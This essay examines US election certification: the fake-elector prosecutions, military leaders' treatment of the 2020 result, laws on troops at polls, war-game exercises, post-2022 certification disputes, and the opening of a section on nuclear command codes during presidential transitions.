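By December 2026 no jury had tried any of the 84 signers over the certificates. One of Arizona's signers, Loraine Pellegrino, pleaded guilty in August 2024 to filing a false instrument, a misdemeanour, and received probation. In Smith's federal case, a grand jury charged Trump with four felonies in August 2023. The Supreme Court then ruled that Trump was immune from prosecution for some of his official acts, and a second grand jury charged him again on a narrower set of facts. Smith dropped the case before trial, after Trump won the 2024 election, because the Justice Department holds that it cannot prosecute a sitting president.

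Prosecutors brought state cases in five of the seven states, but not in New Mexico or Pennsylvania, where the signers had used conditional wording.

| State | Defendants | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arizona | 11 signers and 7 others | One signer pleaded guilty in 2024; prosecutors dismissed the remaining case in June 2026 but plan to seek a new indictment |
| Georgia | Trump, 3 signers and 15 others | Dismissed in November 2025 |
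| Michigan | 16 signers | Dismissed in September 2025, after prosecutors had dropped the charges against one |
| Nevada | 6 signers | Dismissed in August 2026; the state said it would appeal |
| Wisconsin | Chesebro, Troupis and a campaign aide, Michael Roman | Awaiting trial |

The Arizona case failed over the 1887 Act. Prosecutors had not given the grand jurors a copy of it, according to *Mayes will go back to the grand jury* (Gomez 2026). The defendants argued that the Act cleared them because it provided for states that sent more than one slate. A judge sent the indictment back to the grand jury, and the state's supreme court declined to intervene. Attorney General Kris Mayes then dismissed the case "without prejudice" (*Arizona fake electors indictment dismissed by state prosecutors*, FOX 10 Phoenix 2026), which leaves her free to bring it again. Her Republican opponents were unlikely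 to bring it again, but she won re-election in November (*Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes wins reelection, Associated Press calls race*, Schutsky 2026).

Wisconsin prosecutors charged three men with planning the alternate elector papers but did not charge the people who signed them. The men face 11 felony forgery charges and pleaded not guilty in June 2026, according to the Wisconsin Examiner's *Former Trump attorneys, aide plead not guilty in Wisconsin fake elector case* (2026). Troupis has asked to move the trial out of Madison because he says he cannot get a fair hearing there, van Wagtendonk (2026) reported in *Jim Troupis Says He Can't Get Fair Trial in Madison*. If the case goes ahead, a jury may for the first time have to decide whether organising the papers was a crime.

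In November 2025 Trump pardoned 77 people for their part in the effort, including Giuliani, Eastman, Chesebro and many of the signers. The pardon expressly excluded Trump himself. A president can pardon only federal crimes, so it did not end the state cases. None of the main figures faced federal charges at the time, and the usual five-year limit on federal prosecution was about to expire for most of what they had done. The pardon may have more effect on people who consider helping a future incumbent in the same way, since they now have reason to hope that they would be pardoned too.

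## How the military treated the certified result, in practice and in exercises

Senior officers said repeatedly in 2020 and 2021 that the armed forces would not choose the president. They left that decision to the states, the courts and Congress, and named Joe Biden as the next commander in chief only after all three had finished their part. Meanwhile, they served under Donald Trump, who was disputing the result.

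### What military leaders wrote

After a hearing in July 2020, two House Democrats, Elissa Slotkin and Mikie Sherrill, sent written questions to Defense Secretary Mark Esper and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Milley replied in August that courts and Congress must resolve any dispute over the election, and wrote, "I do not see the U.S. Military as part of this process." The House printed the answers with the hearing record.

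Slotkin and Sherrill had asked about orders from someone other than "the legitimate President as certified by Congress". Milley promised to obey the legitimate president "as determined by law", without naming an institution or document. In another answer he gave responsibility for election disputes to Congress, the Supreme Court and "components of the Executive Branch", which works for the incumbent. If the Justice Department had contradicted Congress in January, an officer could not have told from Milley's list which of them to believe.

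Esper gave the same one-sentence answer to most of the questions, that the military would act "in accordance with the Constitution and the law". Trump dismissed him six days after the election. Esper and the nine other living former defense secretaries all signed an article in The Washington Post on 3 January 2021. Eric Edelman, a former defense official, said the organisers collected the signatures between New Year's Eve and New Year's Day (Seyler, 2021, *Defense secretaries' letter warning Trump was signed by all*).

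In *All 10 living former defense secretaries*, Carter, Cheney and colleagues noted that recounts and audits were complete, courts had dealt with the challenges, governors had certified the results and the electors had voted. They concluded that "the time for questioning the results has passed" and that only the formal count of the electoral votes remained. They told the acting secretary, Christopher Miller, and his subordinates to help the incoming administration, and warned that anyone who used the military to settle the election might face criminal penalties. The article names neither Biden nor Trump, and the former secretaries had no authority over any troops.

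The serving Joint Chiefs wrote to the whole force on 12 January, five days after the count ended. The main sentence of *Message to the Joint Force* (Milley, Hyten and colleagues, 2021) gives the date of the inauguration and then the grounds for it, which are that the result was "confirmed by the states and the courts, and certified by Congress". It then names Biden, who "will become our 46th Commander in Chief".

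The memorandum's future tense matters because Trump had eight more days in command, and the memorandum did not shorten them. It uses "certified by Congress" in the loose everyday sense and doesn't mention governors' certificates, the electors or the vice president's announcement. It reports that other institutions had agreed on the winner, so an engineer looking for the document that formally notified the armed forces of the result would not find it here.

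The chiefs' message was also unusual. They wrote it because a crowd had attacked the Capitol, and in an ordinary year they don't notify the troops of who won. Lee (2024), in *The Military and Democratic Transition*, calls the message unprecedented, and the Pentagon filed it in its own log under "Riot, 6 Jan 21".

### The case for acting, and for staying out

In August 2020 two retired army officers, John Nagl and Paul Yingling, published an open letter to Milley. They argued that if Trump lost and refused to leave at noon on 20 January, the officers' oath to defend the Constitution against domestic enemies required Milley to order troops to remove him.

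Joyner (2020), in *Who Decides Who Is a 'Domestic Enemy'?*, answered that no one in uniform has the job of deciding who is president. Trump would stop being president at noon, and the Secret Service or other law enforcement officers could arrest him if he would not go. The chairman also could not lawfully have given the order that Nagl and Yingling wanted, because he controls no forces, as Milley had reminded the House.

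Joyner's example of an officer who decided for himself whether the president was legitimate is Terrence Lakin, an army doctor. Lakin refused to deploy to Afghanistan because he believed Barack Obama was not a natural-born citizen and so could not be president. The judge at his court-martial did not let him argue the point, and Lakin went to prison and lost his commission. The case is good evidence that a lieutenant colonel's private doubts about the president are no defense in a military court. But every state, court and house of Congress had treated Obama as president, so the case is no guide for an officer when those institutions disagree.

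Lee, who directed the Army War College's centre on civil-military relations, finds the usual advice to leave everything to the courts "deeply dissatisfying". Officers swear to defend the Constitution but are expected to stand aside in a constitutional crisis, and she thinks existing theory gives them no guidance on how to do both.

I think Joyner is right about cases where another institution can still settle the matter. He expected the political process to do so, as it had in 1801, 1877 and 2000, but those disputes all ended before the old term did. If two claimants are giving orders at 12:01, a combatant commander who refuses to choose between them does nothing, and that inaction may suit one claimant better than the other.

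### Taking orders from the losing candidate

From election day to noon on 20 January, the incumbent lawfully commands the same forces that could disrupt the preparation of the successor's certificates. An officer who began obeying Biden in December 2020 would have been disobeying the lawful commander, but obeying every order from Trump might have helped him keep the office. Rules about who commands could not solve this problem, so officers had to consider what an order required as well as who gave it.

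A draft executive order dated 16 December 2020, two days after the electors voted, would have directed the secretary of defense to "seize, collect, retain and analyze" voting machines and election records. According to WHYY's *Jan. 6 panel is investigating a Trump administration plan*, the secretary would have had seven days to produce a first assessment and sixty for a final one. If the work had started at once, the first would have been due two weeks before the joint session and the final one on 14 February, 25 days after Trump's term ended.

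Seizing machines at that stage could not have cancelled any state's certificate. But a Pentagon report alleging fraud would have given members of Congress a new reason to object on 6 January, and the states would have lost control of the evidence they needed to rebut the report.

Trump never issued the order. Talking Points Memo reported that it was unclear who wrote it or how seriously he considered it, though at a White House meeting on 18 December a lawyer, Sidney Powell, proposed seizing voting machines. Emails described by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette indicate that Michael Flynn, a retired general and Trump's former national security adviser, worked on a draft with an associate, Phil Waldron. Their 16 December version assigned the seizure to the Pentagon, and the next day's version assigned it to the Department of Homeland Security. Another participant in the effort recalled that Rudy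 Giuliani rejected the idea immediately.

So nobody knows whether Miller or the generals would have refused. According to a book, Milley was worried enough in January to discuss a possible coup with fellow officers. He reportedly told them that nobody could carry one out without the military. He did not deny the book's account in his response, which was covered by Defense One (2021).

A machine that checked only whether an order came from the incumbent would have accepted this one, because Trump was the right person to give the defense department orders on 16 December and still would have been on 19 January. Any ground for refusing the order had to come from the law on what the military may do in an election.

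### Laws against troops at elections

The main prohibition on troops at the polls dates from 1865. *The Military and Elections, Part I* (Orpett, Roberts and Voss, 2026) traces it to complaints that Union troops had interfered with voting in Delaware, Maryland, Missouri and Kentucky during the Civil War. Congress originally allowed troops at the polls only to repel armed enemies or to "keep the peace". President Rutherford Hayes vetoed a bill in 1879 that would have removed the second exception, and Congress did not remove it until 1909.

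The current version, the U.S. Code's *Troops at polls* (2022), forbids military officers and anyone else in the civil, military or naval service to bring or keep "troops or armed men" anywhere an election is being held, unless the force is needed to repel armed enemies of the United States. The penalty is up to five years in prison and a ban on holding federal office. A companion section makes it a crime for members of the armed forces to stop qualified people from voting or to interfere with election officers' duties. A third law repeats much of this as a civil rule, and a 2018 Defense Department directive bars the department's personnel from conducting operations at polling places.

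These laws still allow some service members to help with elections. The National Guard Association of the United States notes that Guard members helped at some polling sites in the 2020 primaries, usually in civilian clothes, and have helped protect elections from cyberattacks.

Congress wrote the rules to protect voting, and they cover the later steps less completely. A county canvass may take place in an office where nobody votes, so the ban on troops at the polls might not cover it, though the ban on interfering with election officers probably would. Neither section mentions governors signing certificates, electors meeting in a state capitol or Congress counting votes. Other laws restrict the use of troops in those places but have wider exceptions. The main one is the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which generally bars the military from enforcing civilian law.

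### Deploying first

How far would these laws hold back a president who was determined to use troops? The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, takes the strict view that a president cannot deploy the military for any purpose connected to an election. Orpett and colleagues, in *The Military and Elections, Part II* (2026), think the sounder legal analysis generally points the same way, but they set out several arguments that a president could use to send troops anyway:

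- The Insurrection Act lets a president use troops against rebellion or serious disorder. A Justice Department opinion from 1968, a page and a half long, concluded that the ban on troops at the polls does not limit this power.
- National Guard troops can carry out a federal mission while their governor still commands them. Some of the criminal laws may not cover troops in that position, although whoever sent them to a polling place could still be liable.
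- A president might claim an inherent power to protect federal property and staff, including postal workers who handle mail-in ballots.
- A president might say that election equipment was under foreign attack, and seize it as a military measure.

Orpett and colleagues find the 1968 opinion badly reasoned. The opinion describes the ban as aimed mainly at subordinates acting on their own, but the senator who introduced the ban said in 1864 that even a president who interfered with voting deserved "the harshest punishment". President Hayes also read the law the opposite way from the opinion, and vetoed a second bill in 1879 because he feared it would override the Insurrection Act on election days.

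A court victory on that argument might come too late. Orpett and colleagues expect that troops could be in place for months while the case went on, and in 2028 the states will have 36 days between election day and the deadline for their certificates. Two federal appeals courts have also said that judges owe some deference to a president's reasons for calling up the Guard. The Justice Department could decline to prosecute, the president could pardon everyone involved, and the civil rule has no enforcement mechanism.

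Courts sometimes act faster than that. In October 2025 a federal judge blocked a National Guard deployment in Illinois within days, and the Supreme Court later refused to let it go ahead. But a seizure of ballots is harder to undo than a deployment. Even if a judge orders soldiers to return the ballots, county officials may be unable to prove that nobody altered them while the soldiers had them.

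This became a concern before the 2026 midterms. Trump said in January that he regretted not sending the Guard to seize election equipment in 2020. In June, Senate Democrats introduced a bill that would require Congress to approve any use of the "armed enemies" exception (Office of Senator Slotkin, *Protect Our Polls Act*, 2026). It had not come to a vote by July. In August, Slotkin (2026) wrote to General Dan Caine, the current chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to ask whether he would refuse an order to send troops to the polls, to seize election materials, or to stop lawfully elected members of Congress from taking their seats.

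Caine replied that the military had "no plans" to do either of the first two things, and that he had not received an unlawful order and did not expect one. NOTUS's *Top General Says Military Has ‘No Plans’ to Deploy to Polls* points out that having no plans does not rule out a later deployment. Caine also repeated Esper's sentence about following the Constitution and the law. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not answered a similar letter by the end of August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has no plans to send troops to the polls* (2026).

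None of the federal interventions that election officials had feared happened on the day of the midterm election. Huseman (2026), in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized*, reports that officials did not know whether their preparations had deterred them. Decisive margins also left little to dispute, and midterms do not decide who commands the armed forces.

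### Three sets of exercises

Because real cases are so rare, several groups have simulated them. The Transition Integrity Project, founded by the law professor Rosa Brooks and the historian Nils Gilman, ran four games in June 2020. About a hundred people took part, including former officials, campaign strategists and journalists. Teams played the two campaigns, elected officials from each party, career government staff, the media and the public. They took turns announcing moves, and dice rolls helped determine whether uncertain moves worked. Brooks described the results in The Washington Post that September.

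| Election result given to the players | How the game ended |
| --- | --- |
| Clear Biden win | A fairly orderly transfer |
| Narrow Biden win | Trump refused to leave and the Secret Service escorted him out |
| Trump wins the electoral vote but loses the popular vote | No agreed president on inauguration day |
| Unclear for weeks | No agreed president on inauguration day |

In the last two games, the players could not agree on who was entitled to command the military or receive the nuclear codes. The third game is more instructive because it began with Trump as the clear winner under the rules. John Podesta, who had chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, played Biden and refused to concede. According to The New York Times, he persuaded the Democratic governors of Wisconsin and Michigan to send rival electors to Congress. The House then recognised Biden while the Senate stood by Trump,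 and the game ended with everyone waiting to see what the military would do.

Six months later Trump's side produced rival electors, but unlike those in the game, they had no governor's signature. The 2022 Act has since made it harder to put forward rival electors, because a state can now have only one conclusive certificate.

The second exercise was about soldiers who reject the certified winner. In December 2021 three retired generals warned in The Washington Post that rogue units might organise to support a "rightful" commander in chief, and urged the Pentagon to rehearse for that possibility. The Vet Voice Foundation, a veterans' group, staged such an exercise on 6 January 2023, which Jesse Moss and Tony Gerber filmed for their documentary *War Game*.

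The players had six hours to respond to a simulated attack on the January 2025 count of electoral votes. Steve Bullock, a former governor of Montana, played a president who had just won re-election. Retired officers and former senators advised him, while another team played the insurgents. Some National Guard troops sided with the losing candidate. The main decision was whether to invoke the Insurrection Act and send in regular forces, and the president got through the crisis without doing so.

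Here the incumbent was also the certified winner, so the players never had to work out whom the military should obey. The exercise tested whether troops would follow a commander whose right to command was clear. Disobedience of that kind is a real danger in a human force, and some people might hope to remove it by automating the force.

The Democracy Futures Project, at the Brennan Center, ran five exercises in May and June 2024 with about 175 participants, including former cabinet members, governors and retired senior officers from both parties. The exercises began after the transfer of power, with an authoritarian president already in office who used federal agencies and troops against opponents. Barton Gellman, one of the organisers, reported that the players acting for the president had a large advantage, and that the others mostly managed to slow them down. This is relevant to certification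 because an incumbent who disputes the result keeps the same powers for another eleven weeks.

Role-play of this kind is useful for finding gaps in the rules. If former officials cannot say who holds the nuclear codes, the law may well be unclear. Role-play can also reveal moves that planners had overlooked, such as a governor of the losing party sending rival electors.

The games are a poor guide to how likely such a crisis is. The organisers chose premises that would produce one, and many of the players already distrusted Trump. The players also risked little. A state official who signs a false certificate may go to prison, and a general who picks the wrong president may face a court-martial, but Podesta faced no such penalty for refusing to concede in a game. The games compressed weeks of court hearings and private phone calls into hours, so players had much less time to back down than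 people would in a real dispute. Evidence of what serving commanders would do is also missing. If the Pentagon has ever run such an exercise, it has not published the results.

### What officers relied on

In 2020–21 officers seem to have relied on several institutions publicly reaching the same answer. The former secretaries cited recounts, courts, governors and electors, and the Joint Chiefs cited states, courts and Congress. Neither group said that a single document settled the matter, and neither Milley's answers nor the memorandum covers what the military would have done if one of those institutions had disagreed.

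The institutions were not fully independent, since Congress counted votes that rested on the states' certificates. But Republicans and Democrats ran different parts of the process, and Trump appointees sat on some of the courts that ruled against him. A false result could have reached the Joint Chiefs with the same backing only if many people with different loyalties had gone along with it.

Officers could also rely on wide agreement among public officials that Biden had won. By mid-December the Republican leader of the Senate had congratulated him, and most foreign governments had done so weeks earlier. In polls at the time, however, most Republicans doubted the result. Agreement may be weaker still on keeping troops away from elections. Lawfare reported in 2026 that 46 percent of the public supported having the National Guard monitor or patrol polling places.

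The military was also cautious about when it made its statements. The Joint Chiefs named the next commander only after every ordinary legal step except the inauguration was complete, so they never had to predict a winner or choose between two. Waiting worked because the other institutions finished thirteen days before the inauguration. Had the count still been in dispute on 19 January, the chiefs could have written a memorandum about the Constitution, but they could not have named the next commander in it.

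## How the reformed process has worked since 2022

The 2022 Act has governed one presidential election. In November 2024 Donald Trump beat Kamala Harris by 312 electoral votes to 226, according to the National Archives' *2024 Electoral College Results*. Harris conceded the day after the election, and Congress counted the votes two months later without an objection. Most of the evidence about how certification works when people resist it comes from smaller contests, in which county officials refused to certify the results or losing candidates kept disputing them.

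### The count of January 2025

All fifty states certified their 2024 results weeks before Congress met, according to PolitiFact. Only Kansas missed the Act's 11 December deadline for the certificate of ascertainment. A statement in the Congressional Record (2025) dates the state's certificate 12 December.

Trump's win in Kansas was not in doubt, but the Act makes a certificate conclusive only if the governor issues it on time or a court orders it. The Congressional Research Service explains that the vice president presents, and the tellers count, the votes of electors whose certificates followed the federal procedure. Under a strict reading, Kansas's certificate did not. Congress sensibly counted the state's six votes anyway. A program that strictly enforced the deadline would have rejected them. Losing six votes would not have changed the result in 2024, but it would have mattered in 2000,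 when George W. Bush won with 271 and could not have spared six.

Gaps in the public record also misled people. Just before the count, a social media post claimed that 22 states would not certify the election. PolitiFact found that some users defended the claim by pointing to the National Archives website, which had not yet posted every state's certificate, even though the certificates existed.

Harris presided over the joint session as vice president and announced her own defeat. The Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that helped shape the 2022 Act, wrote in *A Peaceful Transition* that everything went "without a hitch". No candidate had used the Act's fast track to a three-judge federal court by 10 December 2024. Any such case had to end by 16 December, according to the group's guide *Electing the President* (2024). Candidates will next be able to use the procedure in late 2028.

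### Why 2024 was a weak test

Congress wrote the Act for elections in which someone powerful refuses to accept the result, and nobody powerful refused in 2024. Harris, the losing candidate, presided over the count, and her party raised no objections. Trump, who had fought the certificates four years earlier, had won. The incumbent, Joe Biden, was not on the ballot. Overturning the result would also have required reversing the outcome in three large states, since Harris needed Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin together to reach exactly 270 electoral votes.

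The 1887 Act looked sound under similar conditions. Congress used it for eighty years before having to debate an objection, even though the flaws that Trump's lawyers exploited in 2020 were there from the start. The 2025 count is decent evidence that states can meet the new calendar when no close result forces a long recount, but it gives almost no indication of whether a governor would obey a court order in a contest that decides the presidency, or whether a majority in Congress would accept a certificate it strongly opposed.

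### County officials who refuse to sign

Local officials have tested certification more often. The best-known of the dozens of refusals and threats since 2020 ended quickly:

| Place and election | What officials did | What ended it | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Otero County, New Mexico, June 2022 primary | Commissioners refused to certify | An order from the state supreme court | 4 days |
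| Cochise County, Arizona, November 2022 | Two of three supervisors blocked certification past the state's deadline | A trial judge's order | 3 days after the deadline |
| Washoe County, Nevada, July 2024 | Commissioners rejected the results of two recounts | A petition to the state supreme court and the district attorney's advice | 7 days |
| Waynesboro, Virginia, November 2024 | Board members said in advance that they would not certify | A lawsuit by voters | Decided the day before the election |

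ABC News' *Nevada county votes against certifying recount results* compared the Washoe vote with the New Mexico case, where the county certified its results only after the secretary of state went to the state supreme court. In Washoe, the commissioners changed their votes before Nevada's supreme court ruled.

The main remedy is a writ of mandamus, a court order requiring an official to carry out a duty that the law gives them no choice about. State election officials and candidates can ask for one, and in New Mexico any voter can. Protect Democracy notes that suits by voters are useful before an election, because a candidate who does not yet know the result may not want to pay for a lawsuit.

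Cochise County, Arizona, shows how quickly a court can end a refusal to certify. The supervisors' refusal put more than 47,000 people's votes at risk, Michigan Public (2022) reported. At a hearing on 1 December, Judge Casey McGinley ordered them to meet and certify by five o'clock that afternoon. Ann English, the board's only Democrat, had urged him not to allow even one more day. Peggy Judd, one of the two Republicans who had blocked the vote, joined English in voting to certify. She said "I am not ashamed of anything I did", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Holdout Arizona county certifies election after judge's order* (2022). The other Republican, Tom Crosby, was absent, but two votes were enough. Prosecutors later charged both Republicans.

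Arizona also has a cruder way to finish on time, which is to certify the statewide results without a missing county. According to the Arizona Capitol Times, state appeals judges declined to curb the secretary of state's authority to certify incomplete returns. Leaving out a county would exclude the votes of everyone there. In Cochise, which Republicans controlled, it would probably have hurt the refusing supervisors' own party. But if a county's board and its voters favored opposite parties, it could help the board's party. Votebeat (2024) reported that in 2024 a federal judge, Michael Liburdi, set out ways to get every vote counted on time, including lawsuits and criminal charges against the supervisors.

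Michigan and Colorado allow state officials to certify a county's results if the county will not. In many states, court rules also let a judge appoint someone else to act when an official disobeys an order to do so. Protect Democracy found that officials have so far promptly obeyed orders to certify, so judges have not needed to use these rules for certification. Officials who refuse to certify can also lose their posts. North Carolina's state board removed two county board members in 2023 after they protested certification of the 2022 election.

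So courts have a good record against refusals to certify, but these cases were fairly easy because the officials objected to voting machines or to the system in general, and judges did not have to decide whether particular ballots were valid. Delays are more dangerous in a presidential year. The Brennan Center (2024) warned that losing a few days in one county could put a whole state at risk of missing its deadline.

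### Georgia's certification rules

In Georgia, the attempt to make certification optional came partly from the state government. In 2024 the State Election Board passed rules calling for an "inquiry" and more documents before county boards certified results. Several Republican members of county boards had already declined to certify primaries that year. One of them, Julie Adams of Fulton County, asked a court to rule that she could use her own judgment.

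Judge Robert McBurney ruled against her in October, three weeks before the presidential election. He wrote that if officials could refuse to certify whenever they suspected fraud or error, they would be acting as "investigator, prosecutor, jury, and judge" (Michigan Public, 2024). ProPublica reported that he thought she should have the election documents she had asked for, but that receiving them late would not excuse a refusal to certify.

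A three-judge appeals panel unanimously upheld the duty to certify in July 2025, and the state's supreme court had already rejected the board's rules, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). Officials who suspect fraud can report it to prosecutors after they sign. These rulings are clear, but they came about six months after Trump took office. If McBurney had ruled the other way and the appeals had taken as long, the correction would have come too late for that election.

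The board that wrote the rules may soon have new members, because Democrats won control of Georgia's government in November 2026 (Groves, 2026, *Georgia's election board faces a reckoning after Democratic sweep*). Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger, a Republican, certified the results within three weeks of the vote (Tagami, 2026, *It's official*). Keisha Lance Bottoms was elected governor, so a Democrat will be due to sign Georgia's certificate of ascertainment in 2028.

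### Six months in North Carolina

North Carolina's 2024 election for a seat on the state supreme court is much more worrying. Allison Riggs, the Democratic incumbent, beat Jefferson Griffin, a Republican appeals judge, by 734 votes out of more than five million. Two recounts confirmed her lead. Griffin then asked the state to throw out more than 60,000 ballots. Most came from people whose registration records lacked a driver's licence or Social Security number. Others came from military and overseas voters who had not sent a copy of a photo ID, which the election rules had not required.

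In January 2025 the state supreme court blocked the election board from certifying Riggs while the case went on. In April the state courts decided that most of the ballots should count, but that some overseas voters had to prove their identity or lose their votes. On 5 May Richard Myers, a federal judge appointed by Trump, ordered the board to certify Riggs. He held that the state could not change the rules after people had voted. Griffin conceded two days later, six months after election day.

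Mandamus would not have helped here, because the board was willing to certify and a court was stopping it. The dispute was also about which votes were lawful, so nobody could settle it by adding up the totals again.

Many of the disputed ballots also carried votes for president. Nobody challenged those votes, and the state certified Trump's electors as usual. If the presidency had depended on 734 votes in North Carolina, the same legal question would have been open on 11 December, when the governor had to certify the electors, and on 20 January, when the new term began. Myers's ruling came more than three months into that term.

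### Disputes after the 2026 midterms

The federal government filed the first lawsuit to block a result in November 2026. Two men named Dan Sullivan, the Republican incumbent and a retired teacher, were on the ballot for Alaska's Senate seat. The Justice Department asked a court to stop Alaska from certifying the result if the incumbent lost by fewer votes than the teacher received. Trump said he had ordered the suit.

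Judge Sharon Gleason dismissed the suit two days before the election. She found that the voter registration law the department relied on did not let it bring such a claim. The department also had not explained how its remedy could work without exposing how people had voted (Mollman, 2026, *Obama-appointed judge rejects Trump bid to block Alaska Senate results*). The Democrat, Mary Peltola, won by 12,561 votes, so the 4,767 votes for the second Sullivan could not have changed the outcome. The department dropped its appeal, the state certified the result, and the senator conceded the next day (Hanson, 2026, *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes*).

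This case matters more for 2028 than its outcome suggests. An incumbent president directs both the armed forces and the Justice Department, and the suit was an attempt to use the department to hold up a state's certificate. Gleason's ruling rested on one statute, and another suit could rely on a different one.

In Texas, the Republican Party of Potter County sued on 27 October to stop the state from certifying unless officials counted every paper ballot by hand. It first argued that hackers, foreign governments or artificial intelligence could interfere with the voting systems. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, another Trump appointee, called this "speculation layered on speculation" (Rivas, 2026, *Trump-appointed judge tosses Texas GOP lawsuit seeking to block election certification*). He dismissed the case on 24 November because the party had not shown that it suffered any concrete harm. A presidential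 candidate who had narrowly lost Texas could more easily show harm. The case took four weeks, and in 2028 the states will have just over five weeks between election day and their deadline to certify.

Republican members of canvass boards in six Colorado counties refused to sign the midterm results. The refusals had no effect because a majority of each board signed, and the state certified the results on 27 November (Robinson, 2026, *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*). David Brown, the Republican on Boulder County's board, said he had no evidence of wrongdoing. He objected that certification implies confidence, while the board has no power to examine signature checks, software or the ballots' chain of custody. The county clerk, Molly Fitzpatrick, called the refusal a "political stunt". Some Colorado board members had also refused to sign in 2023 and 2024 (Hausmann,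 2026, *Local Colorado officials won't certify midterms, showing denialism's hold on GOP*).

Brown has a point about what his signature covers. A canvass board vouches for a count, supported by an audit that compares a sample of paper ballots with the machines' records. Its certificate does not prove that the whole system is secure. But refusing to sign does nothing to make the system more secure, and state law gives him other ways to raise his concerns.

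### How states adapted

The 2022 Act gives states 36 days to finish work that used to have a less strict deadline. According to *State Implementation of the Electoral Count Reform Act* (2023), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, states may have to fit the canvass, any recount, any lawsuit contesting the result, and in some states an audit into that time. States vary widely in how much time they have to spare. Delaware's own certification deadline in 2024 was two days after the election, according to CBS News' *When do states have to certify 2024 election results?* (2024).

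Several states changed their laws before the 2024 election to fit the new dates, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Certification Laws in Red, Blue and Purple States Keep Elections Secure*. Arizona was one of the most urgent cases because it had recently made automatic recounts more common, and county officials warned that one might not finish in time. In February 2024, the legislature sped up several steps. Where a state did not act, federal law still overrode its old dates. The Campaign Legal Center's *FAQs on State Implementation of the Electoral Count Reform Act (ECRA)* says that election officials and judges then had to meet the deadline without a state law setting out how.

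The Act does not say what happens if a state's certificate is late. According to the Yale essay, the consequences could range from none to "abject pandemonium". The National Task Force on Election Crises' *The Electoral Count Reform Act and the Process of Electing a President* warned that Congress might not count the state's votes unless a court stepped in. In one case since then, Kansas was late and no harm resulted. But if the certificate were late from a state that decided the election, the losing side could object that the state's electors were "not lawfully certified".

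If a governor deliberately misses the certification deadline or certifies the loser, the Campaign Legal Center expects the real winner to go immediately to state or federal court. The court would have until the day before the electors meet to rule.

### The gaps that remain

In their 2024 book *How to Steal a Presidential Election*, legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Matthew Seligman examined ways to overturn an election under the new rules. They worry more about governors and state legislatures than about vice presidents.

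A cheating governor's best strategy would be to sign a false certificate on the last possible day, leaving the courts five days. That is enough time to deal with a plain lie, because the state will usually have published its own certified totals by then, and a judge can compare them with the certificate in an afternoon. But a competent governor would offer a legal argument, for example that tens of thousands of ballots from one city were invalid because of missing registration numbers. Griffin made that argument in North Carolina, and the courts took six months to resolve it. Court review is therefore a weak safeguard when the dispute is over which ballots are lawful.

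A governor who signs nothing is easier to deal with. The duty to sign is clear, and in the best-known cases involving counties, a court order or a lawsuit was enough to get officials to certify. If the governor defied a court order, a judge in many states could appoint someone else to sign. Congress might not accept that signature, because the Act says the state's executive issues the certificate, although it also gives priority to certificates that courts require. If the state ended up with no electors, the total needed to win would fall, and the candidate who lost the state could benefit. Enforcement by the courts looks fairly strong, but nobody has tried it on a governor.

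Late court rulings are harder to guard against, because the Act can require judges to move quickly, but hard cases still take time. In 2020, Wisconsin's supreme court upheld Biden's victory less than an hour before the electors met, according to the Yale essay. If the 2022 Act had been in force, a ruling for Trump that morning would have come too late to replace Biden's certificate, since a court has to act before the day of the meeting. The cut-off protects the count from endless litigation, but it also means that some correct rulings will come too late to have any effect.

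Lessig and Seligman are especially concerned that a legislature might leave the certificate alone but order the electors, after the voters have chosen them, to vote for the other candidate. States may punish or replace electors who break their pledges, and a legislature might claim that this power also lets it give such an order. The Act requires states to appoint electors under laws passed before election day, but it contains much less about how a state may instruct them afterwards. The legislature would have about six weeks to pass the order, probably with the governor's signature, and the courts would have good reasons to strike it down. The plan would be difficult to carry out, but the Act does not clearly forbid it.

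Finally, majorities in both houses of Congress could ignore the Act, and courts would probably not intervene. The main safeguard is that openly breaking the rules would hurt those majorities politically, but this safeguard is weak if they have a respectable argument.

In *Trump v. Anderson* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a state could not exclude Trump from the ballot under the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars from office people who swore to support the Constitution and then engaged in insurrection. Muller notes that the Court did not settle whether Congress could refuse to count votes for a candidate it considers ineligible. He thinks Congress has that power but should not use it in a contentious case unless it has set a clear rule well before the election. Without such a rule, a majority in Congress could reject a candidate's votes even though every state had certified its results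 correctly, and claim to be enforcing the Constitution.

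## Existing and proposed ways of telling a weapon system who commands it

US nuclear weapons are already part of a system that must switch to taking orders from a new president at a fixed moment. Only the president can order their use, and the officers who receive the order check a code to confirm who is giving it.

### The president's card and briefcase

A military aide follows the president with a briefcase, the "football", which holds strike plans and communications equipment. The president carries a card of authentication codes, the "biscuit". The War Zone's *The Nuclear Football Is Now Following President Joe Biden Around* (2021) explains how the two work together. The president chooses from prepared strike options, with advice from the aide if needed. The president then proves their identity with the codes, which change regularly, and gives the order to the National Military Command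 Center in the Pentagon and to Strategic Command. If an attack has destroyed those centres, airborne command posts can relay the order.

After the military detected and confirmed incoming missiles, perhaps 15 minutes would remain before they hit. Nobody could look into an election dispute in that time, so someone has to settle who the president is before the card goes into use.

Outgoing and incoming presidents normally attend the inauguration together, and one aide hands the briefcase to another. On 20 January 2021 Donald Trump flew to Florida instead. He was still president, so he took a briefcase and his card with him, according to AFP's *Delicate dance* (2021). An officer stood near Joe Biden at the Capitol with a duplicate briefcase. At noon Trump's codes stopped working and Biden received a card of his own. Stephen Schwartz, an expert on American nuclear weapons programmes, had told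 CNN that an aide who went to Florida would leave Trump at noon and bring the briefcase back to Washington.

No president had refused to attend his successor's inauguration since Andrew Johnson in 1869, so nobody had tried a handover at this distance. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who studies nuclear command, told reporters that he saw no technical reason for the handover to fail, but that Trump's absence added needless risk.

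The press reports differ on two details that a designer would need to know. AFP compares Trump's card to an expired credit card, while the NZ Herald compares it to a cancelled one. An expired card stops working by itself, but somebody has to cancel a card. AFP also has Biden receiving his card at noon, while the NZ Herald has his codes starting as soon as he was sworn in. Presidents have taken the oath on either side of noon, so if the old codes lapse at noon, the choice of starting point matters:

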